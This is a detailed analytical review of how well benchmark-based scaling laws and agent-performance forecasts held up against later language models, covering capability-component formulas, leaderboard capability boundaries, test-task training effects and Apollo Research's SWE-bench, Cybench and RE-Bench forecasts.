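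The typical miss on the two language tasks was larger than the conventional 5-point margin, and the forecasts did worse on the later models than on the older held-out ones. A 7-point miss is still not very large for a formula applied this far beyond its data. In the middle of the word-unscrambling curve, it equals misjudging a model's Llama-2-equivalent compute by a factor of about 1.4. The better result on arithmetic is less meaningful, because the formulas predict scores near 100% for most strong models and newer models tend to be strong.

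The published results show roughly how large the errors were on these four tasks, but it is harder to tell whether the formulas were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Ruan and colleagues plotted the new models but did not list their predicted and measured scores or say whether they tended to fall above or below the curve.

### The comparison with training compute

On all four tasks, the curves based on training compute had combined errors three to twelve times as large as the components did. The gap was widest on multiplication, where the compute curve was typically off by 35 points. On Persian question answering, adding the later models more than doubled the compute curve's squared error, so it was typically off by more than 14 points on the new models, compared with about 7 for the components.

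The comparison favours the components a little more than it should. The compute chart leaves out Jamba, so the two methods were not tested on exactly the same models. The usual estimate of training compute is also too high for a mixture-of-experts model unless it counts only the parameters active for each token. If the chart used the full count for the two DeepSeek families, the inputs to its curve were too high. This could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it, because the compute curve had already done much worse on the older models, few of which were mixture-of-experts models.

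The compute charts seem to have the wrong axis label. The label indicates base-10 logarithms, but the axis runs to about 10 in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. That would mean about 10³¹ FLOPs, far more than anyone had used to train a model. The values make sense as natural logarithms, which the May version used.

### School mathematics

Ruan and colleagues also applied the registered GSM8K formulas to the new models. They describe the forecasts as reasonable and report that they were more accurate than forecasts based on training compute. For plain prompting, they write that the predictions are "a bit off", without saying in which direction, but still follow the general trend.

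This reverses the ranking on the older held-out models, where plain prompting had the smallest typical miss of the three.

One explanation is the shape of the curves. With plain prompting, the formula predicts only 6% for a model like Llama 2 7B, so the researchers fitted it mainly on the flat bottom of the curve. An error of 0.3 in X, the weighted sum inside the sigmoid, changes a prediction of 6% by less than 2 points but a prediction of 38% by about 7. An inaccuracy that was hard to see in weak models could therefore become visible as models improved. With chain of thought, the strongest models are near the top of the curve, where the same error in X changes the prediction by only about 2 points.

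The choice of inputs may also have contributed to the misses. None of the seven inputs to the GSM8K formulas is mainly a mathematics test, although MMLU includes some mathematics questions. If a developer trains a model on much more mathematical text, its GSM8K score can rise without a matching rise in the seven input scores, and the formula will predict too low a score. It is impossible to tell whether this happened without knowing whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

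### A new fit on harder benchmarks

The same update includes new fits for GPQA, the hardest MATH problems and BBH. These fits were not registered forecasts. The researchers report that the fits predict performance reasonably well and extrapolate to large models better than fits based on training compute.

A registered formula for BBH already existed, but the update reports a new fit and gives no error for the old formula on the new models. The researchers may have refitted because a leaderboard can prompt and score the same tasks differently from the original experiment. Even so, a failure of the old formula under the new protocol would have been informative, because users of these formulas will often face small changes in how a benchmark is run.

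The paper gives the compute cutoffs for the new fits as 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs for GPQA, MATH and BBH. These figures cannot be right, because Ruan and colleagues say that the harder tasks needed a larger cutoff than usual, but all three are below the usual 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. With the BBH cutoff as printed, the fit could include only about two dozen of the original models, nearly all of which score at chance on MMLU.

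The exponent in the paper's cutoffs should almost certainly be 22, which would make the printed figures ten times too small. The code repository gives cutoffs in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, and in those units the usual cutoff, the compute of Llama 2 7B, is 84. Multiplying the printed figures by ten gives 84 for BBH, 168 for GPQA and 252 for MATH, or one, two and three times the usual cutoff. In the collection, 168 is also the training compute of Qwen1.5-7B, and 252 is that of Gemma 7B and Qwen-14B. The mistake probably has no effect on the results.

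The corrected cutoffs affect how hard the test was. A cutoff of 168 would put 54 of the original models in the fit instead of 47, and a cutoff of 252 would put in 59. Raising the cutoff fits the formula to more models that have begun to make progress, which shortens the extrapolation. On the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had lowered the cutoff instead. Both decisions are sensible, since a curve needs some points on its slope, but the researchers made them after seeing the scores.

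They also left out IFEval and MUSR because open models had made no real progress on them. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, and MUSR tests reasoning over long stories. They left out MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because they judged it too easy to predict. MMLU is one of the inputs.

Leaving out MMLU-Pro removed an almost certain success, while leaving out IFEval and MUSR removed two benchmarks on which the method might well have failed. Excluding those two was technically reasonable, because no method can fit a rising curve to scores that have not risen. But forecasters often most want to know when models will start to succeed at something they can't yet do. The three remaining benchmarks can't be used to test such predictions, because some models had already made progress on them when the researchers fitted the formulas.

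### The formulas without a score

The September update does not test the registered AgentBench and AgentBoard formulas on later models. Those formulas apply to instruction-tuned models, and every model in the new set is a base model. Testing them would have required each new model's scores on the seven inputs and on the agent benchmarks, which take much more work to run.

This is the largest gap in the scoring, because the abstract presents the prediction of GPT-4's agent performance as one of the main findings, and that finding still rests on three held-out scores from models that existed in May 2024. The researchers added a harder AgentBench test for reviewers, but it does not fill the gap because it used a different split of the same models. The July correction hardly changed either formula. The largest change to the AgentBench formula was in the weight on MMLU, which went from 2.46 to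 2.34, and the AgentBoard weights on individual benchmarks stayed the same. Anyone with the scores of later models can therefore still test the registered versions.

### How much a four-month test can show

Registering the forecasts made the later models a stronger test than any held-out split. The researchers published their formulas before Llama 3.1 405B was released, so they could not adjust them to fit it. They also compared their predictions with a baseline on new models and reported the weak result for plain prompting.

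The main limitation is the short time span. Most of the new models came out within four months of the registration, and many came from developers whose earlier models were in the original collection. Training methods usually change gradually from one version of a family to the next, so the relation between benchmarks had little time to change. The result is good evidence that the formulas still roughly worked a few months later, but weak evidence about what would happen after one or two years.

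The researchers also chose the models, measured the scores and judged the results themselves. Public code and data reduce this problem by letting others check the calculations, but they do not show whether a different choice of models would have changed the result. A selection rule set in advance, such as including every open base model above a certain size, would have removed that doubt.

The paper's change log ends with the September 2024 entry and includes no second round of scoring. No independent group appears to have published scores for all eleven formulas, either on these 20 models or on a later set chosen by a fixed rule.

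## Time-ordered tests on thousands of open models, 2024 to 2025

Twenty models from a few months can't show much about drift. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade, posted February 2026) uses about 7,000 results. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the researchers ran the same tests on the remaining models themselves. The leaderboard results in the time-ordered tests run up to March 2025, and the newest models the researchers added came out at the end of 2025.

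Their law predicts the best models' scores from training compute alone, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the component formulas are accurate. If a new training method raises both a model's input scores and its target score, the compute law breaks, but the component formula can stay accurate.

The test can still show which benchmarks moved relative to the others, which matters for any formula that predicts one benchmark from the rest.

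The abstract for the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same data sizes and findings as the February version in different words. The ICML summary for lay readers also attributes the rise in mathematics to better training methods, but the data allow other explanations.

### A curve that 98% of models stay under

For each benchmark, the researchers estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given training compute do not exceed. Each data point is one model, usually a fine-tuned one, paired with the compute used to pretrain its base model. Hundreds of points can share the same compute because popular base models such as Llama 3 8B have hundreds of published fine-tuned versions.

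The researchers avoided using the best score because one unusual model can determine it. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scores 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH, while the next-best version of the same base model scores 36% and 8%.

The boundary has the familiar S-shape:

q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The researchers require β to be zero or more, so the curve never falls as compute increases.

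The fit minimizes the pinball loss, which is 0.098 for a model 10 points above the curve and 0.002 for a model 10 points below it. The total is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. Even a perfect boundary has a total above zero, because the models below it add to the loss, so the figures are useful only for comparing curves on the same data.

The researchers rounded off the pinball loss's sharp corner at zero to make numerical fitting easier. This raises the whole curve, though they describe the effect as confined to a narrow band. The rounded loss is lowest roughly where the average of σ(50r) across models equals 0.02, where r is a model's score minus the curve. If every model at some compute had the same score, the curve would be ln(49)/50 above it, or nearly 8 points too high. The effect is smaller when scores are widely spread. On GPQA, where most models score within a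 narrow range, the rounding puts the curve above nearly every model used to fit it.

### Fitting on one period and testing on the next

The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary on each of the first three and tested it on the next period, but only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Unlike Ruan and colleagues' formulas, the boundary therefore does not extrapolate to larger training runs, so any failure comes from the passage of time.

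This is largely a test of whether fine-tuning improved, because many of the later models are new fine-tuned versions of old base models. Among base models with at least ten versions in the last period, Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, still accounts for 197 of the 1,115 versions.

The mix of base models also changed. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B account for 299 of the 436 listed models in the first period. In the last period, the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families account for 667 of the 1,115. A boundary can rise because training has improved across the field, or because people have switched to base models that happen to be good at one kind of test.

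The researchers compared the S-curve with a constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each band of compute, and an I-spline, which is a flexible curve that can only rise. The table gives averages over the three tests and six benchmarks. Coverage error is the share of models at or below the boundary minus 98%, and calibration error is the average of its absolute value.

| Estimator | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
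|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Constant per compute band | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| S-curve (sigmoid) | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The S-curve and the I-spline have nearly the same pinball loss on the next period, and the S-curve is slightly better calibrated, so four parameters are evidently enough. The S-curve's loss is only a fifth lower than that of a constant, which ignores compute, so knowing compute helps less than one might expect.

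### Results by benchmark

The next table shows the signed coverage error for each test period, in percentage points. Each figure is a simple average of the published values for each band of compute. A negative figure means that more models crossed the boundary than expected, so its sign is the opposite of a residual's. The second column gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs from a single fit to all the periods.

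| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70% | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| GPQA | 42% | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| MUSR | 54% | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | 83% | −4.0 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
| MATH level 5 | 54% | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.9 |

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the error never exceeds 2 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these boundaries transfer reliably to the next generation of open models. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues had refitted their own method on two of these benchmarks, GPQA and BBH.

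A positive coverage error can't exceed 2 points. If every later model lies below the boundary, the share is 100%, which is 2 points above the target of 98%. A boundary that is 30 points too high can therefore have the same coverage error as one that is 1 point too high. The pinball loss hardly separates them either, because it penalizes models below the curve so lightly. On GPQA, the coverage error is at the maximum of +2.0 in almost every band of compute, even for the models used for the fit. The best GPQA scores could have risen by several points without any model exceeding the boundary.

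The researchers refitted the BBH boundary with different amounts of smoothing. The average size of the coverage error for January to March 2025 was 1 point with the amount they used everywhere else and 4 points with very little smoothing. Positive errors cannot exceed 2 points, so an average of 4 means that later models broke through the boundary in some compute bands. On BBH, the amount of smoothing determines whether the boundary looks stable in the last period, although the researchers describe its effect as comparatively mild.

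The four stable results therefore rule out a large jump in the best scores, but not a gain of a few points. They are still informative because the same generous boundary failed on two other benchmarks.

### Where later models broke through

On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, more than the expected 2% of later models scored above the boundary in all three tests. Averaged over the compute bands, the shares were about 4.5%, 3.6% and 3.9%. Each test used a boundary refitted on the period just before it, so one early jump can't explain all three results.

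On IFEval, by contrast, about 6% of models beat the boundary from July to September 2024 and 3% in the next period, but almost none did in early 2025. This looks more like a one-off gain than a steady rise. It may have come from people fine-tuning models to do well on IFEval, which the leaderboard had only recently added.

The failures were concentrated in a few bands of compute. In the first test, 13.5% of models in the top band (7.2 × 10²³ to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs) beat the IFEval boundary and 10.6% beat the MATH boundary. In the third test, 17.5% of models between 2.9 × 10²³ and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs beat the MATH boundary.

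That last figure overstates the change over time. In the same band, 6.5% of the models used for the fit already lay above the curve, so the S-curve was too low there to begin with. The band from 1.6 to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs gives clearer evidence of a change, because only about 1% of the models used for the fit lay above the curve there, compared with 9% of the later ones.

Fine-tuning also raises scores most on IFEval and MATH. Official base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Better fine-tuning methods can raise scores more on benchmarks where fine-tuning contributes a lot.

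Base models' scores also follow compute less closely than the fine-tuned boundary does. On the six benchmarks, a base model scored lower than the one with the next-lowest training compute in 27% to 36% of comparisons, while the rate for the fine-tuned boundary was 5% or 6%. The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than its raw score. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the upper edge of many versions' scores will always be smoother than single scores.

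If the best scores on MATH rose while those on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR barely moved, a formula that predicted MATH from those four would have begun to underestimate the best models. Ruan and colleagues' formulas might have held up better, because one of their inputs is GSM8K, another mathematics test, whose scores probably rose as well. These tests can't settle that question, because each boundary describes the top 2% on a single benchmark, and the top models on MATH may not be the top models on BBH.

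### Models from after the leaderboard closed

The leaderboard closed on 13 March 2025. To see whether its boundaries still held, the researchers evaluated additional models with the same software and settings. They chose most of these by the number of likes on the hosting site Hugging Face, and picked recent official releases by hand, including NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI.

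The sample was less new than its description suggests. Its size is about 2,000 models in the abstract and 2,400 in the introduction, but the appendix's list by base model adds up to 1,346. At least 1,051 of those are versions of base models from before the closure, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2. The only new base models listed separately are Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B, which are all small and have 171 versions between them. Any other new models, such as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, are included in a group of 124 others.

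On five of the six benchmarks, the boundary from the last leaderboard period lay above the best later scores. MATH level 5 was again the exception. The boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute, and the researchers note several outliers from new model families. They give charts but no coverage errors for these models, so it isn't possible to say how often the new models exceeded the boundary or by how many points.

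Some of the new scores may also be too low. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS can reason at length before answering, and a testing set-up designed for 2024 models may not allow for that. The finding that few models broke through on the other five benchmarks would then partly reflect how the researchers ran the tests.

### What a 13-billion-parameter model can reach

The same researchers also fitted a boundary in which the inputs are model size and date. It estimates the 98th-percentile score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in the data:

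| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The MMLU-Pro boundary could triple for a given model size while staying nearly level for a given compute, so the MMLU-Pro figures don't necessarily contradict the stable result above. Developers now train small models on much more text, which raises compute even when size is fixed. A 13-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs when trained on 2 trillion tokens, the amount in Llama 2, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ when trained on Llama 3.1's 15 trillion. The two results also cover different periods, since the researchers' charts go back to 2022, well before the first rolling test.

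More text can't account for all of the rise on MATH. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, the compute boundary for MATH is 54%, far below 94%. One reason for the gap is that the size model includes the newer evaluations, while the compute boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs comes from the leaderboard. The 94% figure is also probably higher than what models had achieved, since it is a fitted value at the very edge of the time trend and the axis on the researchers' chart of these scores is marked only up to 80%. It is much more certain that scores rose than that they reached 94%.

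The researchers conclude that small models have nearly caught up on MATH but not on MMLU-Pro. Their coefficients are consistent with this. If their model uses natural logarithms, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model from late in the period adds about 2 points on MATH and 8 on MMLU-Pro.

### Closed models and two mathematics tests

For closed models, Zhang and colleagues used public scores for systems whose training compute is known or estimated. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, the S-curve fitted about as well as the I-spline, with losses of 0.0054 and 0.0053. On MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, scores did not tend to rise with compute, so compute predicts mathematical ability poorly among frontier models, at least in the range these data cover.

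The study also contains one test that predicts a benchmark from another benchmark, which brings it much closer to an observational scaling law. If scores on two tests each follow an S-curve in compute, their logits (the inverse of the sigmoid) should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The researchers fitted this line for AIME 2025 against MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

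logit(AIME) = −3.32 + 1.14 × logit(MATH-500)

A model that scores 90% on MATH-500 should get about 31% on AIME 2025, and one that scores 95% should get about 51%.

The researchers then checked whether models released after 6 February 2025, which could have trained on the AIME questions, did better than the line predicts. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The check was meant to detect leaked questions, but it also gives no clear sign that the relation between the two tests changed over time. This is an easy case, because both tests measure mathematics and the researchers included the later models in the fit instead of forecasting their scores.

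### Newer models had already pulled ahead at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gave earlier evidence that compute laws go out of date. It compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Moving the cutoff date by a few months did not change the finding, and 36 instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

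The researchers attribute the gap to "training on the test task", their term for developers using knowledge of the benchmarks during training. For example, Qwen's developers put instruction data into the pretraining text, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by checking benchmark scores. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a gap of similar size, 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Leaked questions are a less likely cause. On ARC-C and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, but they led by 12 and 11 points once the researchers rewrote the questions as MMLU-style multiple choice.

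This explanation fits most of the 2024 and 2025 results. A capability boundary follows the best fine-tuned models, many of which were probably already trained on something like the test task. Newer base models should then have little advantage, and the boundary did stay roughly level on four benchmarks. It kept rising on MATH, which suggests that training methods for mathematics continued to improve or that people got better at training for that particular test.

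*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers some evidence for both possibilities. Fine-tuned versions of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by 27% on average, but the lead almost vanished after the researchers used reinforcement learning to correct for how familiar each model was with the task. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on the output of that much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Some of the rise on MATH is therefore probably real, but it is hard to say how much.

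Training on the test task also affects Ruan and colleagues' formulas, because MMLU and GSM8K are two of the most heavily weighted inputs. Gains of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K add about 0.14 to a model's first capability component. A Llama 2 model would need roughly 1.8 times the compute for the same increase. If the target benchmark doesn't benefit from the same training, the forecast will be too high, just as with leaked questions. In the AgentBench formula, for example, a 7-point gain on MMLU raises the forecast by about 4 points in the middle of the curve, whether or not the model has become a better agent.

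## Forecasts of agent performance and what later agents scored

Ruan and colleagues tested their agent formulas only on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A better test comes from the dated forecasts for three agent benchmarks that researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in February 2025. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which the agent has to resolve by changing the code. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems.

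The Apollo researchers wanted to predict how well the best agent available at a given date would perform, so each of their forecasts gives a score and a month.

### Six routes to an agent score

An observational law works only on finished models, so the Apollo researchers added a forecast of general ability and compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from information known in advance.

Two of the six methods predict a benchmark's scores directly, by fitting an S-shaped curve with either release date or the logarithm of training compute as the only input. The other four first use a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general ability from release date or compute, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The intermediate measure is either the first capability component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website (now called LMArena) where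 visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings are relative, and a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

With release date t, rating R and benchmark score Y, the rating route is:

R = a + bt

Y = σ(c + dR) = σ((c + da) + dbt)

The last expression is an S-curve in t, the same form that the direct method uses. Going through a rating therefore gives the forecast more data but doesn't change its form. The line for R can be fitted to every model that has a rating, while the curve for Y needs models that also have an agent score. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had 17 models that they had tested with their own simple set-up, and in any set of 17 models, few are at the frontier.

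### The back-test and the choice of route

The researchers back-tested all six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They say they chose the route from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score because it was competitive in the back-test and its data were available. Developers of frontier models seldom publish training compute, and the component route needs benchmark scores that different developers collected with comparable prompting. Release dates and Elo ratings are public for nearly every leading model.

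The choice is thus weak evidence against capability components. The back-test also used only the first component, whereas Ruan and colleagues used three. That may matter more for agents than for other tasks, because the AgentBench formula depends most on HumanEval, and the third component captures much of what distinguishes HumanEval from the other inputs.

The six benchmarks in the back-test measure question answering and instruction following, and the leaderboard ranks open models. The back-test included no agents or closed frontier models, so it did not directly check the conversion from general ability to agent score, the step the agent forecasts depend on most.

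### What they forecast, and for what kind of agent

An agent's score depends on the model and on the details of its scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. When engineers at Anthropic built a scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they tried several ways for the model to specify a change to a file. The most reliable had the model give the exact text to replace and returned an error unless that text occurred exactly once in the file. Evaluators call this kind of tuning elicitation.

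The Apollo researchers made two forecasts for most benchmarks. The low-elicitation forecast is for a basic, unoptimised scaffold with no extra computation at answer time. The high-elicitation forecast is for the best published result. They made only a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because METR, the evaluator that created it, had done little elicitation.

The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores from around that date. Unlike the other scales, the RE-Bench scale sets 0 at the performance of the starting code and 1 at that of human experts.

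| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Measured | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) | +23 |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | −6 |
| Cybench | low | 55% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5) | up to +27 |
| Cybench | high | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5) | +16 |
| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | 1.13 (Gemini 3 Pro) | +0.40 |

Four of the five forecasts were much too low. The introduction to the Apollo paper gives the SWE-bench figures as 55% and 85% instead of 54% and 87%. With 85%, the high forecast misses by 4 points, which is within the conventional 5-point margin.

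### SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold

The closest match to the low-elicitation forecast is SWE-bench's own Bash Only leaderboard, where every model works in the same minimal loop with a command line and no other tools. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results of a full run on the current models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was first with 76.8%, and all of the top ten scored at least 70%.

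Anthropic reports almost the same score, 77.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over ten trials with a scaffold that had only a command line and a file editor. Both results are 23 points above the forecast. The researchers expected an agent with basic scaffolding to reach 90% in January 2028, so their curve passes through about 77% around January 2027, roughly a year after the models reached that score.

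Some of that gap may come from the scaffolds, since two simple scaffolds can give very different results for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 70.0% on Bash Only, but one entry for it on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard that uses a small subset of the problems, shows 24%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly because Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. If the Apollo scaffold was less effective than the Bash Only one, the models in the original data would also have scored higher with the Bash Only scaffold, and the fitted curve would have been higher. This could account for some of the 23 points, but it is very unlikely to account for all of them.

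The newer models' gains on SWE-bench Verified seem to come mostly from the trained model rather than from longer reasoning at answer time, at least in the case of Claude Opus 4.5. The Apollo researchers had warned that their forecasts left out recent gains from extra computation at answer time, and some of them thought the forecasts too conservative for that reason. But when Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on the benchmark with and without a large budget for extended thinking, it scored 80.6% with it and 80.9% without.

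### SWE-bench Verified at its best

The high-elicitation forecast was much closer, but whether it counts as a hit depends on the score used. The best result that Epoch AI had accepted by the end of 2025 was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6 points below the forecast. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a record of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. That score presumably includes extra computation at answer time, since Anthropic's figure without it is 77.2%. Extra computation is a legitimate form of high elicitation, and the 82% score brings the residual to −5, just inside the margin.

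The researchers had expected a good scaffold to add 33 points to SWE-bench scores in January 2026, but the best published results were only about 4 or 5 points higher than those from a simple scaffold. This is the largest error in their SWE-bench forecasts. In 2024 a carefully built scaffold could make up for much of what a model did badly, but by late 2025 the models did most of that work themselves.

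### What the faults in the benchmark do to the comparison

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two problems as the reasons, and they distort the comparison between forecasts and later scores in opposite directions.

Faulty tests lower scores. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had material faults, such as tests that require a function name the problem never mentions. If all of them were impossible, no agent could have scored above about 84%, so a forecast of 87% could not have come true. The S-curve in the forecast rises towards 100% and does not account for broken problems.

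Epoch AI had put less weight on faults, citing estimates of a 5 to 10% error rate, and doubted that they had held scores to 80%. In its own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so a single agent would have had to solve all of those problems to reach the forecast.

The other reason is that models saw some of the tasks or their fixes in training, which raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. The fixes are in public code repositories, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. Anthropic says it drops any training document that shares more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a benchmark, but a project's code history may not resemble the benchmark's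 files closely enough to be dropped.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems (6% of the benchmark) that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If exposure added as much to Claude Opus 4.5's score with the simple scaffold, the score without it would be about 71%, still 17 points above the forecast. Exposure therefore can't explain the low-elicitation miss, though it may have made it look larger.

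The high-elicitation miss is harder to interpret, because 6 points is about the size of the distortion from either faulty tests or exposure. Faulty tests may have lowered the best score, and exposure may have raised it. The residual of −6 is calculated correctly, but it is weak evidence of whether the researchers forecast real coding ability accurately.

The Apollo researchers predicted that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in late February 2026. By 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% with a minimal scaffold. The March 2026 forecast was right to within six months, while the January 2028 forecast for the simple scaffold was at least 16 months too late. However, Claude Opus 5 left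 only 15 problems unsolved, so if OpenAI's count is right, it passed at least 67 problems with faulty tests, either by guessing the unstated requirements or by already knowing them. A forecast can therefore predict the score correctly even when the score no longer measures what the forecasters meant it to.

### Cybench and RE-Bench

The Cybench result doesn't depend on OpenAI's audit, and even the high-elicitation forecast of 66% was too low. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of tasks on average in a single attempt. Anthropic left out one of the 40 tasks, and counting it as a failure would lower the score to 80%. The agent had a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools, which is closer to high elicitation than to a bare set-up, so the low-elicitation forecast was too low by at most 27 percentage points.

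Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, scored 60% on the same tasks. If the forecast had been checked in October, it would have been 6 points too high instead of 16 points too low. The best score at any date comes from one or two models, so a single release can change whether a forecast is too high or too low.

The RE-Bench forecast was the furthest off relative to the benchmark's scale. It was 0.73, and the best score was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro. That score covers only five of the seven tasks, and the tasks differ a lot in how much an agent can gain, with theoretical maximum scores from 1.25 to 2.53. But including the other two tasks would not bring the average down to 0.73 unless Gemini 3 Pro scored about −0.27 on each, which means making the starting code worse. With zero on both, the average would be 0.81.

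The researchers expected a score of 1.0 in December 2026. Their 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, contains the result but is so wide that few outcomes would have fallen outside it. By spring 2025 there were signs that the score might come early. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* quotes METR's finding that o4-mini, with 32 hours in total for each task, beat the median human expert on average across five tasks. Extra time is also a form of elicitation, so part of the +0.40 may come from agents having longer than they had in the original data.

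### People made some of the same mistakes

In a survey, 421 people forecast the same benchmarks as Apollo for nearly the same date. The table shows the medians and outcomes that Epoch AI published, beside the Apollo forecast that best fits each question.

| Benchmark | Apollo forecast | Median survey forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
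| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, human forecasts and curves were too high by similar amounts, and on Cybench both were too low by similar amounts. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. These overestimates are consistent with the last part of the benchmark being unusually hard, because of faulty tests or for other reasons. On Cybench, some survey respondents wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores. That expectation couldn't have affected the curve, which was still 16 points too low, so both errors were probably due mainly to faster progress than expected.

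The RE-Bench comparison is less fair to the researchers because survey respondents were predicting the best score anyone would get, whereas the Apollo forecast was for untuned agents. The respondents' forecast of 1.1 was nearly exact, but a fitted curve with the same target might have done as well.

### General ability or the conversion to agent scores

A two-step forecast can fail because the models' general ability differs from the forecast, or because a given level of ability no longer produces the expected agent score. On the scale inside the sigmoid, the total error is

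d × (R − R̂) + m

Here R is the actual rating, R̂ is the forecast rating, d is the slope of the curve for that benchmark, and m is the error of the curve itself.

All five agent forecasts use the same forecast of R, and d is positive for each because agents do better as ratings rise. An error in the rating forecast alone would therefore have made all five miss in the same direction. But on SWE-bench Verified, with the same date and ratings, the low forecast was 23 points too low and the high one was 5 or 6 points too high. So at least one of the two curves was wrong, and the 33-point gap between them is the likely explanation.

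It is unclear how much of the remaining error came from each step. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives Gemini 3 Pro a rating of 1501, the highest on LMArena in November 2025. But ratings are relative to the pool of models, which had changed since the researchers collected their data, so 1501 can't be compared directly with a forecast from February. If the true ratings were above the forecast, the first step caused part of the error in the forecasts that were too low, and the high-elicitation curve for SWE-bench was even further off than its residual suggests.

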